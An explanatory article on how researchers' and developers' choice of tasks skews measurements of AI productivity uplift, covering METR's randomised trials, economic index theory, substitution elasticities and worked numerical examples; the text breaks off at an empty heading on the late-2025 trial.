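# Selection effects when researchers choose which tasks to give AI assistants

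## What is measured, and where the choice of tasks enters

A selection effect is an error in a measured average that arises because the cases measured are not a fair sample of the cases of interest. In studies of AI at work, the cases are tasks. Researchers and software developers mostly decide for themselves which tasks to give an AI assistant, and they tend to choose the ones it does well, so an average over those tasks can be far from the assistant's effect on a whole week of work. Selection can also push a measurement down, because people who expect a lot of help with a task may refuse to enter it in an experiment that could require them to do it without AI. Most of the evidence comes from software developers and staff of AI companies, who mainly use coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that read, write and run code on a user's instructions.

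### Two families of measurement

One group of studies measures uplift, which is how many times as much a person gets done with AI as the same person would without it. An uplift of 1x means no change. Because uplift covers a person's whole output, it can be much smaller than the gain on one part of the job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, translated this into an uplift above 2x, since coding is only part of a researcher's job.

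The other family measures what an AI system does alone. Somebody assembles a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and runs the system on it. The agent score is the share of tasks the system completes without human help. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, a system passes a task when its code passes the tests the original human programmers wrote.

Researchers often convert such scores into a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long skilled humans take) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon may not save a person an hour of work, although the number makes it sound that way. In 2025 METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at about one hour. In METR's own trial from the first half of that year, experienced developers were slower with AI than without it,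 and many of their tasks were about an hour long. METR's *Research Update* (2025) attributes part of the gap to how work is scored. Automatic tests check whether code works, while project maintainers also care about documentation, formatting and further tests.

A comparison between an agent and an unaided person also leaves out the person who works *with* the agent. METR (2026), in a note on metrics, calls such comparisons human-grounded and requires a common unit for both sides, such as dollars. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls a person working with AI a "cyborg". It argues that forecasters need to know how the abilities of cyborgs relate to those of AI alone, and that good data on cyborgs do not yet exist.

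Forecasters want this because AI companies use AI to build AI. If the help is large enough, each advance could speed up the next, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures on how the company's own researchers use agents and proposed that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards that point. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tried to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Agent-only tests are also used as evidence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, ran them on public models and found the relevant abilities getting harder to measure. AI companies have better evidence but release little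 of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took from that assessment that capabilities now advance at roughly twice their earlier rate, and reckoned that on a naive extrapolation full self-improvement might be less than a year away.

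### Speed, value and the missing comparison

"Gets more done" can refer to speed uplift or value uplift. Speed uplift is how long a stated set of tasks takes without AI, divided by how long it takes with AI. Value uplift is the increase in the worth of the work produced in a given time, whatever tasks it consists of. METR, which surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. AI can build one much faster than a person could by hand, but the project hardly needs it, so the speed uplift is very large and the value uplift is slight. METR prefers to estimate value uplift because it is closer to a person's contribution to research progress. It also acknowledges that people find value harder to think about, and that many respondents probably think in terms of speed whatever the question.

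Speed is also hard to measure. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) argues that some of the time that AI assistants appear to save has only moved from writing to reading, from now to later, or from whoever makes a mistake to whoever finds it.

Speed uplift also depends on which tasks go into the stated set. The pre-AI task list consists of the tasks a person would do in a period if no AI were available. The with-AI task list consists of the tasks the person does in that period when AI is available, including ones that only AI made worth doing and many that involve no AI. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) showed that, under simplifying assumptions, value uplift is at least the speed uplift on the pre-AI list and at most the speed uplift on the with-AI list. A worker asked "how much faster are you with AI?" could have either list in mind. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's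 staff surveys think of the with-AI list, which would inflate their answers.

Every version of uplift depends on a number that nobody can observe, such as how long a developer would have taken to fix a bug without AI when they actually fixed it with AI. One option is to ask the developer to estimate it, but these estimates can be poor. In METR's early-2025 trial, people overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

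Another way is to show a language model the record of the work and have it estimate how long an unaided engineer would have needed. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, did something similar for work that engineers produced with Codex. It pointed out that without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different, so the estimated saving is an upper bound even if the time estimates are accurate.

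A randomised trial compares two groups of tasks instead of relying on a guess. In METR's design, developers list the tasks they intend to do, and each task is then randomly assigned to be AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. Developers can choose whether to use AI on the first group but must work without it on the second, and they record how long each task takes. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be about equally hard on average. The trial therefore measures the effect of having AI available, including the developers' judgement about when not to use it.

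Trials of AI assistants have produced conflicting results. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), an overview of AI in software engineering, lists a laboratory experiment in which developers finished a set programming task 55.8% faster with an assistant, and METR's first trial, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own mature projects. The two studies differ in their tools, their participants and who chose the tasks.

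### Why it matters which tasks people pick

The choice of tasks affects the measured average speedup because AI does not speed up every task by the same factor. Its ability is very uneven, and how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Ethan Mollick coined the term "jagged frontier" for this. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* repeats an example from Stanford's AI Index, that models that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still cannot reliably tell the time.

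Agents' success also varies across research tasks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), shows that agents completed 79% of their assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch training runs, and 25% of those to write code for inference systems (the software that runs a finished model). These rates cover only work that people had already decided to give to agents, and nobody knows what the rate would be on the work people kept.

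METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead distinguishes tasks where progress is easy to verify from tasks that call for strategic judgement. On the first kind, such as rebuilding existing software or hunting for security holes, agents finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They do much worse on the second. Training may explain some of this difference. Developers often train AI systems on tasks that a program can mark automatically, so METR expects the systems to be better at that kind of work.

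### The three points at which choice enters

People who use an AI assistant every day learn roughly where it is strong, and this affects which tasks they do with it, leave to it, or keep for themselves. OpenAI studied what its research staff delegate by sorting the output of their coding agents into kinds of research activity. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown a great deal, while high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. A success rate computed from those sessions therefore gives almost no information about planning. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month, which makes trends hard to interpret. Infobae reports that the agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, and OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what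 researchers choose to delegate.

The choice of tasks also matters when AI leads people to take on work they would otherwise have skipped. During METR's study of its own transcripts, one staff member reviewed eight pull requests (packaged proposals to change a body of code) and judged that 3.5 of them would not have happened without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time the eight would have taken by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work of this kind, which people do only because AI has made it easy. AI can also make valuable work practical that used to take too much time or money, and a comparison of task times misses that as well.

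The last choice determines what a study can measure. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools and found that more developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% admitted to keeping some tasks out of the study. One reported avoiding any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, for fear that it would be assigned to the AI-disallowed condition. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to that condition. METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low and only weak evidence of the true figure.

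Something similar had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer also submitted well-defined tasks rather than large, open-ended ones, because well-defined tasks were easier to describe to the researchers. Surveys also lose people through nonresponse, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey responded.

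Users pick tasks that AI will probably help with, while benchmark authors need tasks that a program can mark repeatedly with little effort. METR warns that benchmarks may therefore capture only a narrow part of the work. When METR built a small benchmark from 18 tasks in its first trial, it kept only tasks for which the original programmer had written tests, and it noted that such tasks may be more clearly defined than ordinary ones. Neither users' tasks nor benchmark tasks are a fair sample of a researcher's week, and the two sets may differ from each other, so a speed uplift on one cannot be compared directly with an agent's score on the other.

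### A real benefit and a measurement error

Choosing tasks well is one way people get value from AI. Suppose a researcher has ten jobs for the week and gives AI the four it does best. She finishes early and starts on something else. That gain is real and belongs in any estimate of her uplift. If she had handed over the four jobs AI does worst, she might have lost time. METR treats speed uplift on the pre-AI task list as an underestimate of value because that figure leaves out the benefit of shifting hours towards work that AI has made efficient.

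The error happens later, when somebody reports the average saving on the four jobs as the average for all ten. If the researcher instead keeps those four jobs out of a trial, the average over the other six is wrong in the opposite direction, though her actual gain is the same in both cases.

The size of the real benefit depends on how well people judge where AI will help, because they divide their time according to the help they expect, which may not be the help they get. METR notes that large enough mistakes could even put speed uplift on the with-AI list below speed uplift on the pre-AI list.

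A study can remove the choice of tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script (fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model). It randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People could still decline to take part, but participants could not hold back an awkward task or pick one that suited the model, so the pilot leaves out any gain from choosing tasks well. It also had no group working without AI, so it measured one model's advantage over another rather than uplift over working without AI.

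## Economic models of task choice

Simple arithmetic can show how much the choice of tasks changes the measured gain from AI, and two hypothetical cases illustrate most of the effect. In the first, a researcher has a fixed list of tasks and chooses only which ones to do with AI. In the second, an engineer's list changes because AI makes some of the work faster. As AI improves, the error in the measured gain shrinks in the first case and grows in the second.

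### A fixed list of ten tasks

Suppose a researcher has ten tasks in a week, and each would take her four hours by hand. AI would multiply her speed on them by 4, 2, 1.5, 1.2, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The first task would take one hour with AI. The last would take eight, because she would have to explain the problem, check the output and repair it. She knows these factors, so she gives AI the four tasks it speeds up and does the other six herself.

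The four tasks she gives to the AI would have taken 16 hours by hand. With AI they take 1, 2, 2.67 and 3.33 hours, a total of 9 hours, so the speed uplift on them is 1.78x. The other six still take 24 hours, so her whole week takes 33 hours instead of 40, a speed uplift of 1.21x. If her employer made her use AI for everything, the ten tasks would take 42.8 hours and the speed uplift would be 0.93x, which is a slowdown.

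All three figures are correct. A study of her AI sessions would find 1.78x, because those sessions contain only the tasks she handed over. The effect of having AI available during that week is 1.21x, which is the kind of figure METR's randomised trials are designed to estimate. The effect of AI on her tasks in general, including the ones she did herself, is 0.93x. A careless study could get a fourth figure, 2.18x, by averaging the four factors directly instead of adding up the hours.

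Holding tasks back from a trial pushes the result the other way. If she held back the task that AI speeds up by a factor of 4, for fear of having to do it without AI, the remaining nine would take 36 hours without AI and 32 with it, so the measured speedup would be 1.13x. If she held back all four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would show no speedup.

Now suppose that a new model doubles every factor, and a later one triples the original factors.

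| AI's speed on every task | Handed-over tasks only | Whole week, AI where it helps | Whole week, AI on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.78x (4 tasks) | 1.21x | 0.93x |
| Doubled | 2.07x (9 tasks) | 1.87x | 1.87x |
| Tripled | 2.80x (10 tasks) | 2.80x | 2.80x |

The gap closes because she hands over more and more of the list, until she hands over every task. Until then, the average speed-up on handed-over tasks is a poor guide to progress. When the AI becomes twice as fast on every task, that average rises by only 16%, from 1.78x to 2.07x, because it now includes five tasks with weaker speed-ups. The uplift on her whole week rises by 54%.

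The gap closes completely only if AI eventually helps with every task, so a job with many tasks that AI could never shorten would keep a gap however good the models became. For example, if the tenth task were a meeting that AI could never shorten, tripling the other nine factors would give a speedup of 3.10x on the handed-over tasks and 2.56x on the week.

### A day that changes when AI arrives

The researcher with ten tasks finishes seven hours early and leaves that time unused. Real people tend to fill it with work that AI has made faster.

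METR's May note gives the example of a software engineer who spends eight hours a day writing documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes her an hour by hand, and before AI she finishes four of each a day. AI then speeds up pull requests by a factor of g but does not speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes 4g pull requests a day.

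On the pre-AI task list, her four documents still take four hours and her four pull requests take 4/g hours. The speed uplift is 8/(4 + 4/g), or 1/(0.5 + 0.5/g). The with-AI task list has four documents and 4g pull requests. It would take 4 + 4g hours by hand and takes eight with AI, so the speed uplift is 0.5 + 0.5g.

Calculating value uplift requires a rule for what the work is worth. METR assumed that a day's work is worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. This is a simple case of a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. Under this rule, a day of eight pull requests and no documents is worth nothing, and a person who wants the most valuable day will always split her time evenly, however much AI speeds up either task. Her day is worth √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI and √(4 × 4g) = 4√g with AI,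 so her value uplift is √g.

| Speed-up on pull requests (g) | Speed uplift, pre-AI list | Value uplift | Speed uplift, with-AI list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 5 | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3.00x |
| 8 | 1.78x | 2.83x | 4.50x |
| 20 | 1.90x | 4.47x | 10.50x |

METR calculated values for speed-ups of 2 and 5, and the same formulas give the values for other speed-ups. At a speed-up of 2, measuring the wrong one of these quantities would cause only a small error. At a speed-up of 20, one list gives a factor of less than 2 and the other a factor of more than 10, for the same engineer with the same tool.

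The figure for the pre-AI list cannot exceed 2x, because half of that list is documents, which AI does not speed up. The figure for the with-AI list grows almost in proportion to g. At a speed-up of 20, the engineer produces 80 pull requests a day, and the 10.5x figure means only that writing them by hand, along with her four documents, would take 84 hours, a workload no engineer without AI would have attempted.

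Because the split in this example is even, the value uplift is exactly the square root of the product of the two list figures (1.33 × 1.50 = 2, and the square root of 2 is 1.41). This shortcut doesn't work for other splits.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the July METR note on Anthropic's code output, used the same formula with the same half-and-half split to estimate researcher uplift from lines of code. He chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he has substantial doubts about it. If coding takes 30% of the time, an eightfold rise in coding output gives a value uplift of 1.87x instead of the 2.83x from an even split.

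### Why the value lies between the two lists

The value uplift falls between the two list figures in every row of the table, as METR's ordering of the three requires. The argument for that ordering assumes only that the engineer chooses her tasks for the day well.

With the eightfold speed-up from AI, she could finish her old list of four documents and four pull requests in 4.5 hours, so in a full day she could do 1.78 times as much of both. If 1.78 times the output is worth 1.78 times as much, her value uplift is at least 1.78x. The true figure is higher, because she can do better by moving hours towards pull requests.

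With AI, she produces 4 documents and 32 pull requests in a day, which would take 36 hours by hand. In eight hours without AI, she could have produced 1/4.5 of that, or about 0.9 of a document and 7.1 pull requests. She chose to produce four of each instead, so four of each must have been worth at least as much. AI therefore cannot have multiplied the worth of her day by more than 4.5.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) set out the assumptions behind this in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note. The person divides her time to get the most value, which requires accurate beliefs about how AI affects each task. AI never makes a task take longer, which is reasonable if she can always ignore it. Her aims stay the same before and after. Doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much.

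That last assumption is easy to doubt, because a second set of memos is rarely as useful as the first. Without that assumption, value uplift could mean how much longer the pre-AI level of achievement would take without AI, or how much longer the with-AI level would take, and the two figures would differ. The pre-AI list gives a floor for the first figure and the with-AI list gives a ceiling for the second, so the lists no longer bound a single number.

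Economists have known this result for a century from measuring the cost of living. When the price of some goods falls, shoppers buy more of them, and a statistician has to decide whether to price the basket people used to buy or the one they buy now. A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change in living costs lies between the two estimates. The same reasoning applies to AI if we treat hours as money and the time a task takes as its price, so that AI lowers the price of some tasks. A Laspeyres index, which uses the old basket, undervalues this discount because it leaves out the extra purchases, while a Paasche index, which uses the new basket, overvalues it.

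The two indices can differ greatly. In the draft post *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, METR economist Tom Cunningham (2026) imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Few people spend much on gold, so by the old basket the machine is worth almost nothing. But once gold is that cheap, people make ordinary things out of it. Someone who now spends 1% of their income on gold would have needed about twice the income to buy the same things at the old price, so by the new basket the machine has doubled their income. The real benefit is much smaller, because they would mostly have used steel or bronze before.

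Trials of AI may use neither the pre-AI nor the with-AI basket of tasks. METR thinks developers in its 2025 trials plausibly chose tasks at prices between the pre-AI and with-AI ones, which makes sense because they expected to have AI on about half of the tasks they listed. The result would then apply to a mix of the two baskets, and it is hard to say whether it is above or below the value uplift.

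### The elasticity of substitution

How much the list of tasks changes depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in an input causes, with the other inputs held fixed. The elasticity of substitution applies the same idea to a choice between two kinds of work. If the time needed per unit of coding falls by 1% relative to other work, the amount of coding done relative to other work rises by σ percent.

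A low σ means the two kinds of work are complements. Kwa's example is left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. A high σ means they are substitutes, like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the middle case, with σ equal to 1, and it is the only one in which people spend the same share of their time on coding however fast coding becomes.

If coding took a share s of the day before AI, and AI speeds it up by a factor g, the value uplift is

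((1 − s) + s × g^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this expression divides by zero, so economists use its limit, g^s. When s is one half, this is the square root of g, as in the engineer's example. Her eightfold speed-up gives the following results for other values of σ.

| σ | Share of the day spent on coding with AI | Pre-AI list | Value uplift | With-AI list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 11% | 1.78x | 1.78x | 1.78x |
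| 0.5 | 26% | 1.78x | 2.18x | 2.83x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 50% | 1.78x | 2.83x | 4.50x |
| 2 | 89% | 1.78x | 4.50x | 7.22x |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 100% | 1.78x | 8.00x | 8.00x |

The AI is equally fast in every row, but the value of the engineer's day rises by a factor of between 1.78 and 8, so even a perfect measurement of g would not determine the increase. With perfect complements, the engineer does her old tasks faster and increases them all in the same proportion, so all three figures agree. With perfect substitutes, she stops working on documents entirely.

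The column on time shares suggests a solution. Cunningham points out that someone who knows what share of the day went to coding before and after AI can work back to σ, and from there to the value. If coding has fallen from half the day to a quarter, σ is about 0.5.

Estimating the output gain from only one of the two time shares, before or after AI, can be misleading. Cunningham considers a fivefold speed-up on work that fills 10% of a person's time. If the 10% is the share before AI, output rises by 8.7% when σ is 0 and by 40% when σ is 2. If it is the share after AI, output rises by 40% when σ is 0 and by 8.7% when σ is 2. The results swap because the same share after AI implies a different share before it. At σ = 0, where the kinds of work are complements, the task must have taken about 36% of the person's time before AI. At σ = 2, where they are good substitutes, it took about 2%, and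 the person has since moved towards it. A 10% share before AI and a 10% share after AI imply the same gain, 17.5%, only at σ = 1.

Estimates of AI's effect on the economy often assume σ = 1 with little evidence. Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how much time AI saved in a hundred thousand conversations, and the estimate was 80%, a fivefold speed-up. People regularly used Claude for about 11% of the work, weighted by wages, in O*NET, an American database of occupations and their tasks. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of about 17%. This method comes from Hulten's theorem, which says that a small gain in one activity raises total output in proportion to the share of spending on that activity. A fivefold speed-up is not small, so the method holds only if the shares of time people spend on each task do not change, which is the σ = 1 assumption.

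METR also objected to how broadly the tasks are grouped. O*NET lists broad activities, such as translating written material, while Claude's users bring particular requests, such as translating one paragraph into French. A translator might spend the same total time on translation but shift towards paragraphs that suit Claude. Translation's share of their time would then look stable, but the fivefold figure would apply only to those paragraphs. METR notes that, with enough shifting of this kind, a very high speed-up on the observed tasks is compatible with almost no gain in value, even if the formula is correct.

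There is little direct evidence on σ in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate how well researchers' labour can replace computing power for experiments, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive. As an easier alternative, they propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Nobody seems to have measured σ well between coding and writing.

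### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly helps with substitutes. He writes that language models let him get through 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but that much of it is fact-checking, literature reviews and charts he would otherwise have skipped. He compares this to buying a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. Buyers get a nicer car but do not save the difference in price, because they would never have paid full price for the Cadillac.

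Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI makes them quicker, can distort estimates of time savings. Suppose a dashboard takes ten hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and a researcher who used to build one a month now builds five. She would have built the second if it had taken eight hours, the third at six, the fourth at four and the fifth at two, so those are the hours the extra dashboards are worth to her. The first dashboard saves her nine hours. The others take one hour each, so they bring her net gains of 7, 5, 3 and 1 hours, and her total gain is 25 hours a month. An estimate based on the tasks she did before AI would give nine hours, and one based on the tasks she does with AI would give 45, because it counts nine hours saved for each of the five dashboards.

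Now suppose she never built dashboards by hand, and each of the five is worth two hours to her. Her real gain is five hours, but the estimate is zero from the pre-AI list and still 45 from the with-AI list. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill illustrate this with a demand curve, which shows how many tasks a person does at each time cost. The true gain is the area under the curve between the old cost and the new one, and each list's estimate is a rectangle instead. For Cadillac tasks the curve is L-shaped, because the number of tasks stays near zero until the cost becomes tiny, so the with-AI rectangle can be too big by any factor.

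Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already reduced the effort, but not by enough to make him bother. Months of work now took minutes, and the gain felt enormous. But he had built almost no apps before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with the effort they used to require. They suspect that such tasks partly explain why workers feel so much more productive while national output grows only modestly, though slow adoption would produce the same pattern.

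A few hours of AI-assisted work a week can distort the average speed uplift. In METR's example, an academic spends 10% of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI didn't speed up the other 90%, the average uplift would be 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9x across the tasks the academic does with AI available. It would be 1x across the tasks the academic did before AI, which didn't include the website.

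If the academic spends time sensibly, the website cannot be worthless either. Kwa uses this reasoning to set a minimum value for what he calls barely useful code. His colleagues at METR have built a web page for watching long-running agents, a diagram of every dependency in a project, and a complete second version of a project's statistics for one sanity check. He estimates that AI speeds up most work like this by less than 25 times. If people are right to spend an hour on it, the code must be worth at least one twenty-fifth as much, per hour it would have taken by hand, as the code they would otherwise write.

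Cunningham doubts that a single elasticity can describe such work, because demand for gold, or for apps, may hardly change until the price falls very far and then jump. He suggests experiments instead. Researchers could ask people which of their tasks they would do with AI and which without it. They could also make AI slightly more annoying to use, by adding a five-minute form to every task or slowing the chatbot's replies, and see which tasks people drop. If someone drops a task because of a five-minute form, the task was worth little more to them than the time it took.

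### Hunters, fishers and handed-over tasks

Labour economists have studied a similar problem since 1951, when A. D. Roy asked whether the best hunters hunt and the best fishers fish. In his model, each person has some skill at both and chooses whichever pays better. In *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, David Autor (2026) stresses that the average wage of people who chose to fish generally differs from what the whole population would earn by fishing, because the fishers are not a random sample of it.

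Tasks can take the place of the workers. Each task has two possible durations, one by hand and one with AI, and the researcher picks the shorter. An observer sees only the duration she picked. Economists call this selection on gains, because the cases that receive a treatment are those that benefit most from it. The choice depends on the ratio of the two durations. Even if AI writes a two-line email faster than it does anything else, a researcher will type it herself if she is faster.

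Autor's version of the model assumes that skills follow a bell curve, and making the same assumption about speed-ups shows roughly how large the error can be. Suppose AI leaves the typical task unchanged at 1x, and about two thirds of tasks fall between half speed and double speed. A person who hands over only the tasks that AI speeds up hands over half of them, and the typical speed-up among those is 1.74x. If better AI moves the centre of the curve to 2x, she hands over 84% of her tasks, and their typical speed-up is 2.44x, which is 22% higher than the typical speed-up across all her tasks. With the centre at 3x, the excess is 9%. The error shrinks, as it did in the ten-task week, but never reaches zero, because a bell curve always has a tail of tasks that AI slows down.

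Autor also applies the model to heart attacks, for which hospitals choose between surgery and drugs. The patients best suited to surgery gain a great deal from it, but the benefit may be negative for the least suited. Good results among the patients a hospital operated on would therefore not show that the patients it treated with drugs should have had surgery too. A manager who sees a large speed-up on the tasks that staff gave to AI makes the same mistake by ordering them to use it for everything, which turns a 21% gain into a 7% loss in the ten-task week.

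*The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honoré and Heckman, 1990) measures the effect of choice by comparing a market in which workers choose their trades with one in which trades are assigned at random. Under Roy's assumptions, earnings are less unequal when workers choose. A randomised trial can assign tasks at random too, but it assigns only permission to use AI, so people can still decline to use it. To measure AI's effect on tasks in general, a trial would have to force people to use it.

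### What the models leave out

These examples assume that people know exactly how much AI will help, but real people have to guess. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that when companies do not optimise perfectly, their spending shares reflect what they believe about each input. Small mistakes reduce uplift only slightly. If the researcher with ten tasks also gave AI the tasks with factors of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, she would lose about an hour and a half and her uplift would fall from 1.21x to 1.16x. If she instead gave it only the four tasks it does worst, her uplift would be 0.81x, so she would be slower than with no AI.

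Mistakes can also push the value uplift outside the range that the two lists are supposed to set. Suppose the engineer with a twofold speed-up on pull requests wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents. She moves two hours over to documents and ends the day with six documents and four pull requests. That list would have taken ten hours by hand, so its speed uplift is 1.25x, compared with 1.33x for her old list. The value uplift is only 1.22x, which is below both.

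Enjoyment can raise speed uplift while lowering value uplift. Kwa thinks writing code is often more fun than it used to be, and that people may spend longer on it as a result. If the engineer with an eightfold speed-up spends six hours a day on pull requests instead of four, the speed uplift on her with-AI list rises from 4.5x to 6.25x, while her value uplift falls from 2.83x to 2.45x.

The formulas also assume that a pull request is worth the same whether or not it was made with AI. If pull requests made with AI were worth a fifth less, because they were harder to maintain or longer than necessary, the engineer's value uplift at a twofold speed-up would be 1.26x. The two list figures would remain 1.33x and 1.5x.

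Quality may also depend on how hard people try. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models workers who choose how much effort to put in. When AI help is dependable, workers put in less effort and still produce more. When the AI sometimes fails, making it better at the tasks it completes, without making it fail less often, can lower average output, because workers respond by trying less and in some conditions this reduces output more than the better AI raises it. This is a theorem about a model, not a finding about real offices, but it conflicts with the assumption in the ten-task week that faster AI can only help.

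The models also assume that work comes in separate pieces, but METR concedes that there is no standard way to divide it, and the division affects the result. One of the researcher's ten tasks had a speed-up of exactly 1, so handing it to AI saved no time. That task might consist of two halves of two hours each, one that AI does in one hour and one that takes three hours with AI. If she splits the task and hands over only the first half, it takes three hours in total, and her uplift for the week rises from 1.21x to 1.25x even though the AI has not improved.

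Finally, people may use AI on a task that it slows down in order to learn how to use it. METR lists such learning as one reason why time spent today may reflect hopes about the future. Similarly, in Autor's hospital example, regions that perform more surgery get better at it. In any of these calculations, three hours a researcher loses in a week to experimenting with AI would look like a mistake, but what she learns might be worth more than the lost time.

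## Randomised trials in which developers bring their own tasks

METR has run two trials in which software developers brought their own tasks and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. In the early-2025 trial, developers took longer when they could use AI. In the late-2025 trial, which began that August, they seem to have been faster with AI, but so many developers stayed out or kept tasks out that METR is now changing the design.

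### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly work on large open-source projects. On average, they had five years' experience with their project, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed issues (bug reports, feature requests and other work that a project needs) and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long they spent on each issue, including any changes they made after code review.

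The developers finished 246 issues, 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed. The AI-allowed issues took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with average forecasts of a 39% cut among 34 economists and a 38% cut among 54 machine learning experts.

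By chance, the AI-allowed group got slightly harder issues. The developers forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes each without AI, and the AI-disallowed ones 106 minutes. A plain comparison of average times gave a 34% slowdown. The 19% figure comes from a regression, which in effect compares issues that had similar forecasts.

Developers could always ignore the AI, so they should not have been slower when allowed to use it if they judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism led developers to use it where it slowed them down. This breaks one of the assumptions behind the ordering of the two task lists, that AI never makes a task take longer. The setting probably mattered too, since the developers knew their projects very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes that Cursor generated.

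Cheating and inaccurate time reports do not seem to explain the slowdown. METR's staff found AI use in only 3 of 54 screen recordings of AI-disallowed work. On issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports.

### Which issues the developers brought

METR asked each developer for at least ten issues totalling 20 to 40 hours of work, with large issues split into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The average issue took two hours. About half of the issues were not on the project's own list, and developers tracked those separately for the trial.

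The tasks were all real work that the developers wanted to contribute. Several developers said the issues were their usual kind of work but smaller, and one described them as "sampled from the small end". The trial also left out code review and design discussions, which take up part of an open-source developer's time.

Small issues are probably better defined than a developer's usual work. AI tends to do better on well-defined tasks, so this could have made AI look more useful than it is. But expert developers also do better on well-defined tasks, which leaves AI with less to add. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether, on balance, the choice of issues made AI look more or less useful than it is.

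The uncertainty arises because uplift is a ratio. Suppose a vague issue takes a developer six hours with or without AI, an uplift of 1x, and she then writes it up clearly. If the clear version takes three hours by hand and two with AI, her uplift rises to 1.5x. If it takes two hours by hand and three with AI, her uplift falls to 0.67x. In both cases she is faster than before, with and without AI. To find out which case applies, the trial would need to include versions of the same issue with and without the write-up.

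The developers' familiarity with their work probably made AI less helpful to them. AI slowed them down more on issues where they rated themselves as experienced, and on issues they could do without looking things up. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence, because the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. A trial in which people bring work they know well could therefore show less uplift than one in which they bring work that is new to them.

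Becker and colleagues also considered whether keen AI users would decline to take part because they would have to work without AI on half of their tasks. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but after the trial one developer said they were unlikely to take part in another for that reason.

### The late-2025 trial

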